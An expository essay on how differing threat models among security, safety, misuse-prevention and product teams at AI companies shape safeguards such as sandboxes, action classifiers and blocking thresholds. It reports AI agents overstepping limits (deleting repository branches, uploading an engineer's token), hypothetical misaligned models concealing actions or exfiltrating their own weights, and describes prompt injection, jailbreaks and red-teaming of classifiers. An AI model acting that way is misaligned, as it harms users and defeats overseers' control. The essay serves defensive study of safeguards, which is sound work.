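# How Differing Threat Models Inside AI Organisations Shape Their Safeguards

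## What a threat model is and which teams hold one

A threat model is a statement of what a group wants to protect, who or what could harm it, how they could do so, and what the group assumes is safe. Threat modelling comes from computer security, where engineers use it to decide which defences a system needs. AI developers use the term "threat model" more loosely, for almost any account of how an AI system could lead to serious harm.

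Several groups inside an AI company work from threat models. A security team protects the company's systems and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and sabotage. Safety teams try to reduce the harm the model does, whether through its own conduct or through malicious use. A product team builds and runs the service that customers pay for. Each group builds safeguards, meaning measures that prevent, detect or limit harm, against the harm it expects. Groups that expect different harms therefore build different safeguards, which all end up in one product.

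### From threat model to safeguard

The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, written by fifteen practitioners, reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result was good enough. Most of the difficulty is in the second question, and a usable answer to it has several parts.

Suppose an AI company sells businesses a coding agent, a language model that reads a customer's code, edits files, runs commands and fetches web pages, often with the customer's passwords and access tokens within reach. A security engineer at the company might want to protect the access tokens from an outsider of modest capability, who can publish a web page but cannot log in to the customer's network. The outsider could use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent will read so that the agent follows them as if they came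 from the user. If this works, the outsider gets the tokens and can log in to the network. The engineer also assumes that the customer's own staff are honest.

Because the tokens have to leave over the network, the company's safeguard is to confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that can connect only to approved addresses. If the company couldn't assume that its staff were honest, the same sandbox would offer very little protection, because an employee with a login could copy the tokens without the agent's help. The company would then want access rules and logs.

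Each of these statements is a premise, and changing one can call for a different safeguard. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, give an example from message transmission. Alice sends Bob a message *m*. If the only danger is noise on the line, she attaches a checksum, S = CRC(*m*), a short value computed from the message, which Bob recomputes and compares. An adversary, Eve, can defeat this by altering the message and attaching a new checksum. Against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob share. The two cases have the same asset and consequence but different sources of harm. The second safeguard also adds the assumption that Eve does not have the key.

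Threat models often leave the attacker's capability vague, but the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) specifies it. The document is part of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI and, according to the European Commission, concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. It defines an outside attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure already in place but no prior access to the target. It treats attackers who already have access separately, as insider threats, and includes AI models among them, along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

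*Owner-Harm*, a preprint by Zhang and Jiang (2026), tests one safety system on two benchmarks and shows how closely a safeguard can fit its threat model. The system caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm, a benchmark of general criminal requests, with no false alarms. It caught 4 of 27 tasks from AgentDojo, in which injected instructions turn an agent against the business that deployed it. The exact size of the gap means little, because the AgentDojo sample is small and the benchmarks differ in more than the source of harm. Still, even the top of the 95% confidence interval for AgentDojo (5.9% to 32.5%) is far below the AgentHarm result.

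The term "threat model" can cause confusion because its meaning varies between fields. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* uses "risk modelling" instead, because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use), suggests that what alignment researchers call a threat model is close to what safety standards call a hazardous event. Two colleagues may therefore agree that they need "a threat model" while one expects an analysis of an attacker and the other expects a description of how things go wrong.

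### Misuse, misalignment, accident and intrusion

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment is behaviour in which the system itself pursues something its developers or users did not intend. An accident is harm that nobody intends, which happens because the system errs or someone relies on it wrongly. Intrusion is breaking into the company's systems to steal, alter or sabotage what is there.

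*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its own approach, sorts risks in much this way, by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because measures against a hostile person differ from measures against a hostile AI system. Its measures against misuse are restricting access to dangerous capabilities, training the model to refuse, and monitoring use. Its approach to misalignment is to try to train the model well and, in case that fails, to treat it as an untrusted insider whose access needs limits. The paper places the theft of weights under misuse rather than in a separate category for intrusion. It also has a category for structural risks, which are harms that arise among many people, organisations or systems with no single one at fault, but leaves them aside as hard for one developer to address.

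Threats are harder to sort by cause in practice. If a coding agent sends a file of access tokens to an outside address, an attacker may have planted the instruction in a web page, or the user may be a criminal working through someone else's code. The agent may also be pursuing a goal of its own, or it may have mistaken the address for one of the customer's. The network log could look the same in all four cases.

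Anthropic faced this problem with its own coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier, a model that scores each action and blocks some of them, stands in for the user's approval. It lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

- overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the task but goes further than the user would allow;
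- honest mistakes about how much an action will affect;
- prompt injection;
- a misaligned model with a goal of its own.

Anthropic's internal log includes real cases of overeagerness. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic argues that blocking the action works whatever the cause, but it tuned the classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes because those were the cases it had examples of. It reported that it did not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice.

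Misuse is missing from that list. The classifier judges an action by whether the user authorised it, so other safeguards must handle users who want to do harm. The priorities are also the reverse of Google DeepMind's. Shah and colleagues consider only harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment and put mistakes out of scope because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause such harm. Anthropic's engineers were thinking of deleted branches and damaged databases. The two choices are compatible once each team specifies how severe a harm it has in mind.

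The categories can also overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned model that might recruit a malicious person to help it copy out its own weights, and they would apply measures from both areas in that case. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though alignment need not do so in principle. If they are right, work that reduces one of these risks can't be assumed to reduce the other.

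### Safety and security

Most companies and regulators divide the field with two older words, and there is no settled agreement on where the line between them falls.

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A security problem needs an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. They use "misuse" more broadly than usual, applying it to both safety and security. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice to a trusting user is a safety case, while an attacker who gets past the chatbot's filters to obtain malicious code is a security case.

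Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, while security means protecting the system from surroundings that are often hostile. Khlaaf therefore considers threat modelling suitable for attacks on a system but poor for measuring the harm a system does. Security scoring schemes rate vulnerabilities, and their scores are subjective. A safety risk assessment starts from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and rates each by severity and likelihood. One hazard Khlaaf describes is a software error that corrupts the speed limit in a self-driving car and makes it accelerate out of control. A team that looked only for attackers could easily miss this error. A safety assessment can still include a threat model,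 because a threat can be one kind of hazard.

The two definitions agree on the standard cases and part on the others:

| Case | Lin and colleagues: intent | Khlaaf: direction |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the model's weights | Security | Security |
| The coding agent deletes a customer's database by mistake | Safety | Safety |
| A customer tricks the agent into writing malware for an attack on others | Security | Safety |
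| Line noise corrupts a file on its way to the agent | Safety | Security |

The third row matters most for an AI developer because its safeguards are in large part meant to prevent this kind of misuse. A misaligned model that copies out its own weights is harder still to classify. Lin and colleagues count misaligned objectives as a safety matter. Under Khlaaf's definition, the classification depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the model, it is harming its surroundings, but if the system is the company's network, the model is a threat to it.

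*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the dispute by treating what needs protection and whether there is an adversary as separate questions. The paper gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its refusals, which yields bomb-making instructions too crude to use. Someone concerned with harm to the outside world may see little danger, while a security specialist sees a failed safeguard, whatever the output. An adversary also changes the probability of a fault, because one that occurs by accident once in a million times can occur every time if an attacker controls the trigger.

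Other papers use the words "safety" and "security" differently. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) uses safety as the broader term, covering both accidental and adversarial harm. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that the label depends on the source of risk being considered, not on how a rule is written. For example, a ban on deleting production databases reads the same whether the concern is an agent that makes mistakes or one that has been hijacked. It is therefore safer to ask a team what it assumes about risk than whether it calls its work safety or security.

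### How an AI developer divides the work

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (version of 19 October 2026) names four areas. Security means preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. Safeguards means preventing dangerous use, both through its products and within Anthropic itself. Alignment means ensuring that the models do not autonomously cause harm and that they behave in line with the company's constitution, its published account of how Claude models should behave. Policy means setting out and arguing for ways governments can manage AI risks across the industry. The first three correspond fairly well to intrusion, misuse and misalignment.

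These areas group goals rather than departments. Anthropic writes that many of the goals need people in different departments to coordinate. One goal belongs to no single area. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have comprehensive records of its critical AI development work, with AI systems searching them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Security and alignment staff would then use the same records to look for different culprits.

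The definition of alignment also combines requirements with safety, which Khlaaf would separate. Behaving in line with a constitution is a requirement, meaning something the developer wants. Safety, in Khlaaf's sense, covers the harm a system can cause even when it does exactly what its developer wanted.

None of the four areas is devoted to accidents or to the product. Leaving out the product is natural in a safety document, but product teams have a threat model too, even if they seldom write it down under that name. They want to protect the customer's work and willingness to keep using the service. The dangers they see are safeguards that block legitimate work, constant interruptions that drive users away, outages, and over-reliance, where people trust output they should check.

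Some of these premises appear in Anthropic's post on auto mode, though not in its "Threat model" section. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, and users accept 93% of the requests. Anthropic concludes that people stop paying close attention, so the prompts are annoying and protect users less than they seem to. In tests on employees' real use, auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic notes that even this rate would be a serious usability problem in long tasks if every wrong block ended the session. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the mode would become the default for new sessions in most plans from 14 August, so these considerations now affect a great many users.

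Four teams might start from the premises below when thinking about the coding agent sold to businesses. These premises are illustrative and simpler than any real team's view.

| Team | Where it expects harm to come from | What it takes to be safe | Safeguard it would build first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Outsiders who plant instructions in files and web pages, or who break in to steal tokens or weights | The customer's own staff | A sandbox with approved network addresses and short-lived access tokens |
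| Alignment | The agent itself, which may exceed its instructions or conceal what it does | The people who give it instructions | Monitoring of the agent's actions, with human review of suspicious ones |
| Misuse prevention | A small number of customers who want malware or help with an attack | The agent's obedience to its developer's rules | A classifier on requests and outputs, with checks on who the customer is |
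| Product | Interruptions, wrongly blocked work and outages | Customers' review of the code before they use it | Fewer approval prompts, and an easy way to undo changes |

Most entries in the third column are things another team worries about. The security team trusts the customer's staff, but the misuse-prevention team expects an occasional attacker among them. The misuse-prevention team counts on the agent to obey its rules, but the alignment team doubts that it will. The product team relies on customers to review the agent's code, though the 93% acceptance rate for approval prompts gives some reason to wonder how carefully they do it.

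## Why teams in one company start from different premises

A company's security team may trust a customer's staff while its misuse-prevention team, working on the same coding agent, does not. Research on organisations suggests that teams differ in this way because their members train in different professions, see different data and are judged by different measures of success, and because departments lose information as they pass it on. Most of this research concerns office software, vehicles or spacecraft, so applying it to AI companies takes some inference.

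In *Technological Frames* (1993), Orlikowski and Gash define a technological frame as the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that people use to understand a technology in their organisation. A frame covers what the technology is, why the organisation acquired it and how people will use it from day to day. People who train or work closely together tend to share a frame, and they rarely state it or reflect on it. Two frames are congruent if they cover the same topics and contain similar views on them. When important groups have incongruent frames, Orlikowski and Gash expect difficulty and conflict over how to build and use the technology.

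A threat model is roughly the part of a frame that concerns harm, and much of it may stay unwritten. An engineer who assumes the customer's staff are honest may never think of this as an assumption, so a colleague who assumes the opposite has no statement to object to.

In *Interpretive Barriers to Successful Product Innovation in Large Firms* (1992), Dougherty described a similar problem in product development. Departments had separate "thought worlds", which kept people from combining their knowledge of technology and the market. The firms' product routines made the problem worse. Successful innovators overcame both barriers, so thought worlds need not be permanent. An AI company similarly needs to combine knowledge, because a realistic threat model for the coding agent depends on both how attackers steal tokens and how customers actually use the agent.

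### Professional training

Some evidence on professional training comes from people who secure cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machinery such as cars or industrial plants. *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani, 2021) draws on interviews with eleven security experts from consultancies, software companies and firms that build vehicles and equipment. Experts with a background in control systems concentrated on whether an attacker could take control of the physical parts, while those with a background in information technology concentrated on whether an attacker could read the data, alter it or make it unavailable.

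If a car sends diagnostic data over the internet, an information technology specialist might ask whether an outsider could change the data on that link, while a control engineer might ask whether the outsider could use the link to operate the brakes. Experts from both backgrounds used STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six kinds of threat, including tampering and denial of service. The control specialists combined it with an analysis of how the physical parts could fail, so the two groups still looked for different things despite sharing a method.

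The interviews can't show that training caused the difference. Jamil and colleagues did not ask all participants to analyse the same system, and people trained in control systems are more likely to work for firms that build machines. Participants also found it hard to apply their knowledge of one cyber-physical domain to another, which suggests that experience with a particular kind of system matters as well as profession.

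An experiment could separate these influences better, but Tuma and Van Der Lee (2022) knew of none that had tested how analysts' diversity affects the risk analysis of a technical system. In *The Role of Diversity in Cybersecurity Risk Analysis*, they published a plan for one, with education among the variables. They also cited earlier findings that novices report disproportionately many threats of tampering, denial of service and information disclosure, while experts produce a more balanced list. Those findings concern the amount of training, so they are weak evidence of how professions differ.

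Orlikowski and Gash's field study suggests that a shared career can matter more than rank. From February to June 1991, they studied a consulting firm with more than 10,000 employees as one of its offices began to use Lotus Notes, a program for email and shared databases. They conducted 91 interviews, 32 with technologists and 59 with consultants, managers and administrators. Contrary to expectation, the consultants and their managers understood Notes in much the same way. Orlikowski and Gash attribute this partly to the firm's promotion system, because junior consultants hoped to become managers and were learning to think like them. The technologists, who had mostly spent their careers outside that system in programming and computer support, understood Notes differently from its users in several ways.

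### What each team sees

People with the same training can still form different premises if they see different things in their work. In an example from Orlikowski and Gash, technologists know that a database system is highly adaptable, but its users see only one structured screen and conclude that the system is inflexible. Both conclusions are reasonable given each group's experience.

For *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*, Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 developers, architects, security engineers and project managers at 15 companies. One software developer in logistics described encryption as a rarely used part of the applications, because a ready-made library handled it and developers never came into contact with it. The developer had stopped thinking of encryption as part of the system, although the applications still used it.

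When Hermann and colleagues asked participants to list the security features they developed, 14 named authentication, which checks who a user is, and only two named logging. Six more mentioned logging later in the interview. Logging may come to mind less readily because logs are most useful to people who investigate incidents, and many developers never do that work. A dishonest employee with a valid login would pass authentication, so a team that thinks of authentication first and logging last has a weak defence against insiders.

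The way a company sorts its data can also lead teams to different premises. Suppose that one request in a thousand to the coding agent is malicious, and that a classifier sends human reviewers 90% of the malicious requests and 1% of the others. About one in twelve of the requests the reviewers read would be malicious. A product analyst who reads a few hundred requests at random would probably find none. If asked how common attackers are, the reviewers and the analyst could give very different answers without either being careless. But the reviewers' queue isn't typical of all traffic, and the analyst's sample is too small to show that there are no attackers.

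Some harms don't appear in anyone's data. Tuning a classifier to known examples, as Anthropic did for auto mode, is sensible, but it focuses mostly on failures that someone has already noticed. An alignment team worried about a model that conceals its actions would expect the usual logs to contain few examples of concealment, whether or not the worry is justified.

### Measures of success

In Orlikowski and Gash's study, Alpha's chief information officer hoped that Notes would change the firm's culture and how it served clients. When asked how he would judge its success, he cited 6,000 users, 100 servers and about 200 databases. Other technology managers gave similar answers. These figures don't show whether consultants learned from one another, which was the main reason for choosing Notes over simple email. Orlikowski and Gash think the technologists' criteria likely reflected how the firm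 assessed them, since it often judged them on how the technology performed, not how the business did.

With limited staff and time, the technologists put installation ahead of training. They also assumed that consultants would object to courses and could work the software out for themselves, and that the firm's existing rules on security and confidentiality were good enough. These assumptions made a fast installation look reasonable. The study doesn't establish whether the measures produced the assumptions or the technologists already held them. It also covers only one firm during the first months of one product.

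Each team in an AI company could measure its safeguards in a way that seems to confirm its own premise. A team that counts the attacks its classifier blocks can report a rising number while attackers move to a route the classifier doesn't cover. Similarly, a product team can report that users are finishing more tasks when those users are approving actions without reading them.

In January 1986, seals in one of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s solid rocket boosters failed, and the shuttle broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) summarises her study of the decisions that led to the launch. NASA expected the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters to be technically rigorous, to control cost and schedule, and to follow procedure. After earlier flights, they had found damage to the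 boosters that they did not fully understand, but concern about cost and schedule kept them from halting flights for the lengthy tests they needed.

The group followed every procedure, and Vaughan argues that this reassured its members that their official rating of the boosters, "Acceptable Risk", was correct. But they could complete every required step without understanding why the boosters were behaving as they did.

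### Information lost between departments

A mistaken premise in one group would matter less if other groups could see it and object. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure prevents people from knowing and understanding what happens elsewhere in it. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because people in each department see little of other departments' work, and distance and rank separate them further.

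Specialist language adds to the problem. Vaughan recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the presidential commission that investigated the accident had not understood the language NASA's managers used, and so had not understood how they made decisions. Sending people more information doesn't always help, because rules that require wide distribution can leave staff with more paper than they can read, and executive summaries leave details out.

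NASA's Flight Readiness Review was meant to counter structural secrecy. Before each launch, work groups presented their risk assessments to people from outside the group, who looked aggressively for flaws. However, the shuttle had 60 million component parts, and the reviewers depended on oral briefings from the groups that had done the engineering, so they could challenge only what those groups presented. The booster group repeatedly defended its position with quantitative data until senior administrators and safety officials accepted it. According to Vaughan, the review worked well as a review, but its dependence on these briefings made it poor at detecting mistaken basic assumptions.

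Vaughan returned to the subject in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (NASA, 2006), after the loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. NASA's internal safety staff were in no better position. They relied on the agency for funding and authority, and they couldn't run independent tests to challenge an existing assessment. On the eve of the *Challenger* launch, engineers argued in a teleconference against flying in unusually cold weather, and nobody told a safety representative about the call. Safety staff did attend the management meeting about debris that had struck *Columbia*, but they raised no challenge.

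The commission on *Challenger* had tried to fix this by recommending a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety offices at its centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw.

Vaughan's evidence comes from two disasters, which limits how far it generalises. She describes the conditions behind structural secrecy as common to all organisations, but most never have an accident of this kind, so the idea can't predict which ones will fail. It does explain how a wrong premise can survive a careful review.

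In an AI company, the team that builds a classifier may also choose the attacks used to test it. If that team thinks only of outsiders, the test will include no attacks by insiders. A manager who reads that the classifier stopped nearly all of the attacks can't tell from that result that insiders were left out.

### Do teams disagree about the threat or about what matters?

The four causes so far explain why teams might believe different things. Teams might also share the same beliefs but have different priorities. A product team might agree that attackers will probably steal access tokens but still prefer to avoid the cost of a safeguard. Or it might want the safeguard but lack the money or authority to build it.

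Of the 26 participants in Hermann and colleagues' study, 22 supported the view that security features are important but less important than functionality. One developer gave the order of priority as "functionality, performance, security". Seven mentioned that customers see no business value in security features.

But some of the same evidence could point to different premises. Six participants said they often urged customers to give security more priority because of the damage an attack could do, but customers rarely took the risk seriously. Those customers may have thought an attack was unlikely, or they may have accepted that it was likely but cared more about something else. The interviews record only the developers' side, so they can't show which explanation is right.

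*AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, by Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), suggests another possibility, that some developers may have the right premise and priorities but not know what to do next. Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 developers who build software on AI models trained by others, surveyed 86 practitioners and compared the concerns they raised with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The developers were generally well aware of safety concerns but often did too little about them, particularly when preparing a project and choosing a model. The main difficulty was a lack of guidance from policy and regulation, made worse by poor documentation and gaps in knowledge.

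Awareness in that study may be higher than usual, because people who volunteer for an hour-long interview about their AI work may be more thoughtful about it than most. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face and interviewed 13. Neither this study nor the one by Hermann and colleagues set out to sample frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. Their results are evidence about software work in general, and staff at a frontier developer, who often specialise in safety or security full time, could differ in either direction.

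Vaughan compared the two explanations directly in her research on *Challenger* and concluded that the disaster resulted from a mistake, not misconduct. The accepted account, which she calls the "amoral calculator" model, was about priorities. NASA needed income from frequent flights, so its managers supposedly knew the launch was dangerous, ignored their engineers and broke rules to keep to the schedule. When Vaughan checked NASA's documents, she found that the actions the commission had identified as violations conformed to NASA's rules, and that engineers and managers had together accepted the risk from the boosters for years.

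Priorities still played some part. In the final teleconference, the engineers had to prove that the flight was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that a flight was safe. Setting the burden of proof partly means choosing whether to risk a needless delay or a lost shuttle, and that choice depends on values as well as beliefs.

In other cases, priorities seem to explain most of what happened. Vaughan cites documents in which Ford executives weighed the cost of redesigning the Pinto car against a monetary value for the lives a redesign would save. She also cites Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct in public organisations, only two of which showed careful weighing of costs and benefits. That finding suggests that deliberate calculation is not the usual cause of misconduct, though people can have strong priorities without calculating.

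### Telling a premise from a priority

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, considers a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Someone who wants more safety can find techniques that sacrifice less usefulness, or persuade the developer to give up more. Redwood separates two reasons the developer might resist, which call for different remedies. The developer may have different priors, meaning initial estimates of how likely the danger is, or different values, such as a greater concern for commercial success.

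Evidence can resolve a difference in priors, although Redwood Research expects the evidence about misaligned AI to be confusing enough that developers will discount some of it. A difference in values requires something closer to negotiation, and staff might threaten to quit, for example. Redwood Research also describes a developer that shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but has to hurry because of a competitor. Its post is about a whole company and the people trying to influence it, but the same distinctions can apply between teams.

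A simple model shows why a team's decision alone doesn't reveal its reason. Let *p* be the team's estimate of the chance that someone steals a customer's tokens in a given year, *L* the loss if that happens, and *r* the share of this risk that a safeguard removes. Let *C* be the safeguard's cost in lost use of the product, and *w* the weight the team gives to that cost. The team will want the safeguard if

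*p* × *r* × *L* > *w* × *C*.

Suppose a theft would cost $5 million, the safeguard would remove 80% of the risk, and the lost use would cost $200,000 a year. A team that gives a dollar of lost use the same weight as a dollar of theft (*w* = 1) will want the safeguard if it thinks the chance of theft is above 5%. The security team estimates 10%, so it wants the safeguard. The product team refuses. It may think the chance is only 1%, which is a difference of premise. Or it may agree on 10% but give lost use three times the weight (*w* = 3), perhaps because the company judges the team on use. Its threshold is then 15%, so it refuses because of a difference in priority.

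To find out which is true, the company can first ask the product team for its estimate. It can then change one thing at a time and see whether the decision changes:

| Why the product team refuses | Its estimate | If evidence convinces everyone that the chance is 10% | If the team gives lost use a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It thinks theft is unlikely | 1% | It accepts | It still refuses |
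| It gives lost use triple weight | 10% | It still refuses | It accepts |
| It wants the safeguard but lacks money or authority | 10% | It still can't act | It still can't act |

The test only works if the changes are moderate. Evidence that theft was 20% likely would persuade even a team that gives lost use triple weight, and even a team that thought theft very unlikely would accept a safeguard that caused no lost use. In either case the product team would change its decision without revealing why it had refused.

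Beliefs and priorities can also influence each other. In Vaughan's account, production pressure at NASA affected engineers and managers before they consciously reasoned about a choice. Similarly, a product manager whose pay depends on how much the product is used might sincerely come to believe that attacks are rare. The manager would report an estimate of 1%, and the company would treat the dispute as one about premises, even though the incentive had created the manager's premise. If the estimate rose after the company changed the incentive, with no new evidence about attacks, that would suggest the incentive had influenced it.

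Even teams that agree on a safeguard may start from different premises. Redwood Research points out that a company under pressure from regulators, the public or its own employees may choose the measures that best satisfy those groups. A team that accepts a safeguard because of such pressure may not share the beliefs or values of the people who proposed it.

Teams may also adjust their estimates once they know which decision depends on them, so estimates written down before a dispute are more informative than those given during it. Vaughan could test the accepted account of the *Challenger* accident largely because NASA had recorded its risk assessments and launch decisions for years beforehand.

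## How a premise sets the strictness of a safeguard

A classifier gives each request a score, and someone at the company has to choose the score at which blocking starts. The score rarely proves that a request is harmful, so the best cut-off depends partly on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. Two teams can therefore agree about what the evidence shows and still want different cut-offs because they assume different base rates.

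### The blocking rule

Suppose a customer asks the coding agent for a program that tries a long list of passwords on a login page. The customer may be testing their own site or attacking someone else's. The company can mistakenly block a harmless request, causing a loss *B*, or allow a harmful one, causing a loss *M*.

Let *p* be the probability that the request is harmful, given everything the company knows about it. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *B*. Letting the request through has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Blocking is cheaper when

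*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* / (1 − *p*) > *B* / *M*.

The left side of the second inequality is the odds of harm, which is the chance that the request is harmful divided by the chance that it is harmless. A 20% probability of harm, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. The company should block when these odds exceed the loss from a false block (*B*) divided by the loss from a missed harm (*M*). *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard rule to AI models that review code, but writes it in terms of the probability of harm, *p*: block when *p* is at least *B* / (*B* + *M*).

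Bayes' theorem shows how to work out the odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds of harm before anyone looks at the request, and they come from the base rate. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence points to harm. If 20% of harmful requests mention a list of passwords and only 0.2% of harmless ones do, that feature has a likelihood ratio of 100. The posterior odds are the odds of harm after the company takes this evidence into account.

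Putting the two formulas together, the company should block when the likelihood ratio is greater than *B* / *M* divided by the prior odds.

Suppose the misuse-prevention team and the product team disagree only about how common harmful requests are. Both consider a missed harm 1,000 times as bad as a false block, so both will block a request once the odds of harm exceed 1 to 1,000.

| | Misuse-prevention team | Product team |
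|---|---|---|
| Assumed base rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Likelihood ratio needed to block | About 10 | About 1,000 |
| Odds of harm if the likelihood ratio is 100 | About 1 to 100 | About 1 to 10,000 |
| Decision on that request | Block | Let through |

The misuse-prevention team blocks this request even though it thinks the customer is about 99% likely to be harmless. The product team may find that excessive, but given how it weighs allowing harm against blocking a harmless request, it would also block any request it thought had more than about a 0.1% chance of harm. It allows this one because it puts the chance at about 0.01%.

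### Costs that look like beliefs

The product team could reach the same cut-off for a different reason. Suppose it accepts that one request in 10,000 is harmful but thinks a missed harm is only 10 times as bad as a false block. It will then block a request when the odds that it is harmful reach 1 to 10, which again requires a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. It would make the same decision on every request as a team that thought harmful requests were a hundred times rarer and a missed harm a hundred times worse.

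As with the dispute over token theft, the team's decisions can't show which explanation is right, because the cut-off depends only on the prior odds multiplied by *M* / *B*.

The company can also lower the cut-off by making false blocks less harmful. When auto mode blocks an action, Anthropic returns the reason to the agent, which usually finds another way to proceed. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If a design like this reduced the harm the product team assigns to a false block to a tenth, the likelihood ratio needed to justify blocking would fall from about 1,000 to about 100. The team would then be close to indifferent between blocking and allowing the password request, even though its view of attackers had not changed.

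False blocks can also do harm beyond the interruption itself. OpenAI let its automated code reviewer miss slightly more problems in return for fewer false alarms, because it expected users to bypass a slow or noisy system. A full estimate of *B* should therefore include some of the harm from problems that go uncaught when users switch a safeguard off.

Language models can let the severity of an error affect their estimate of its probability, although the algebra treats the two separately. Kudum and colleagues gave four AI code reviewers a set of software patches, half of which had failed automated tests, and asked how likely each patch was to fail. They then changed the stated severity of the errors, so that accepting a bad patch was ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one. The patches and the evidence stayed the same, but the reported probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points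 on average. The direction of the change differed between models, so the greater severity did not simply make them more cautious.

Some of this movement was noise, since the models also gave varying answers to identical prompts. For three of the four, though, changing the costs clearly had a larger effect than repeating the prompt. Under the 10-to-1 costs, all four models did worse than if they had rejected every patch. Losses fell for all four when Kudum and colleagues instead took the probabilities the models had given under equal costs and applied the 10-to-1 rule to them in ordinary code.

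The experiment involved no human teams, but it is relevant to any company that puts the evidence and the blocking policy into one prompt. A stricter policy may change the model's estimate of the facts as well as the cut-off for blocking.

### Average use and determined attackers

The blocking rule treats each request as a single draw from all the requests the company receives. This assumption fits accidents and casual misuse better than it fits an attacker who keeps trying.

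Suppose a safeguard misses 0.1% of harmful attempts, and the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the others. The chance that it stops all of 1,000 attempts is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance that it fails at least once is about 63%. A team concerned with the average attempt would call this safeguard 99.9% effective, but a team that must prevent every harmful attempt from succeeding would expect it to fail.

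Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same request, sending a blocked request 1,000 times won't get it through. The 0.1% would then be the share of harmful requests that always get through, and an attacker who found one could reuse it or pass it on. Attackers also learn from each block, though the company can suspend their accounts after a few blocks. Accidents can cluster too, because an agent that misreads "clean up old branches" for one customer may misread it for many others.

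A test of auto mode shows how much it matters whether attack attempts are independent. In its August 2026 announcement that auto mode would become the default, Anthropic describes a prompt injection evaluation it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. If all 720 were independent, a true success rate above about 0.4% would be hard to reconcile with that result. But Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. If repeats of one scenario always end the same way, there are only 72 independent results, and the limit rises to about 4%. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model, so the test shows little about an attacker who adapts to the current one.

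Developers can measure the adversarial case more directly by paying people to try to break the safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over roughly 1,700 hours, red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, or about 0.005 per thousand attempts. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions. The rate is useful for comparing versions of the classifier, but it isn't the chance that an attack will succeed, because whoever finds a vulnerability can reuse it.

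The effort needed to find the attack, 30 hours in this case, is easier to compare with a threat model, but it depends on who is trying. For an earlier version of the system, participants in the paid programme found no single attack that got it to answer every test question about as fully as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain, after substantial effort with automated tools. A company that expects attackers with months of time and a large budget should give more weight to the experts' result.

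### Trust, placement and logs

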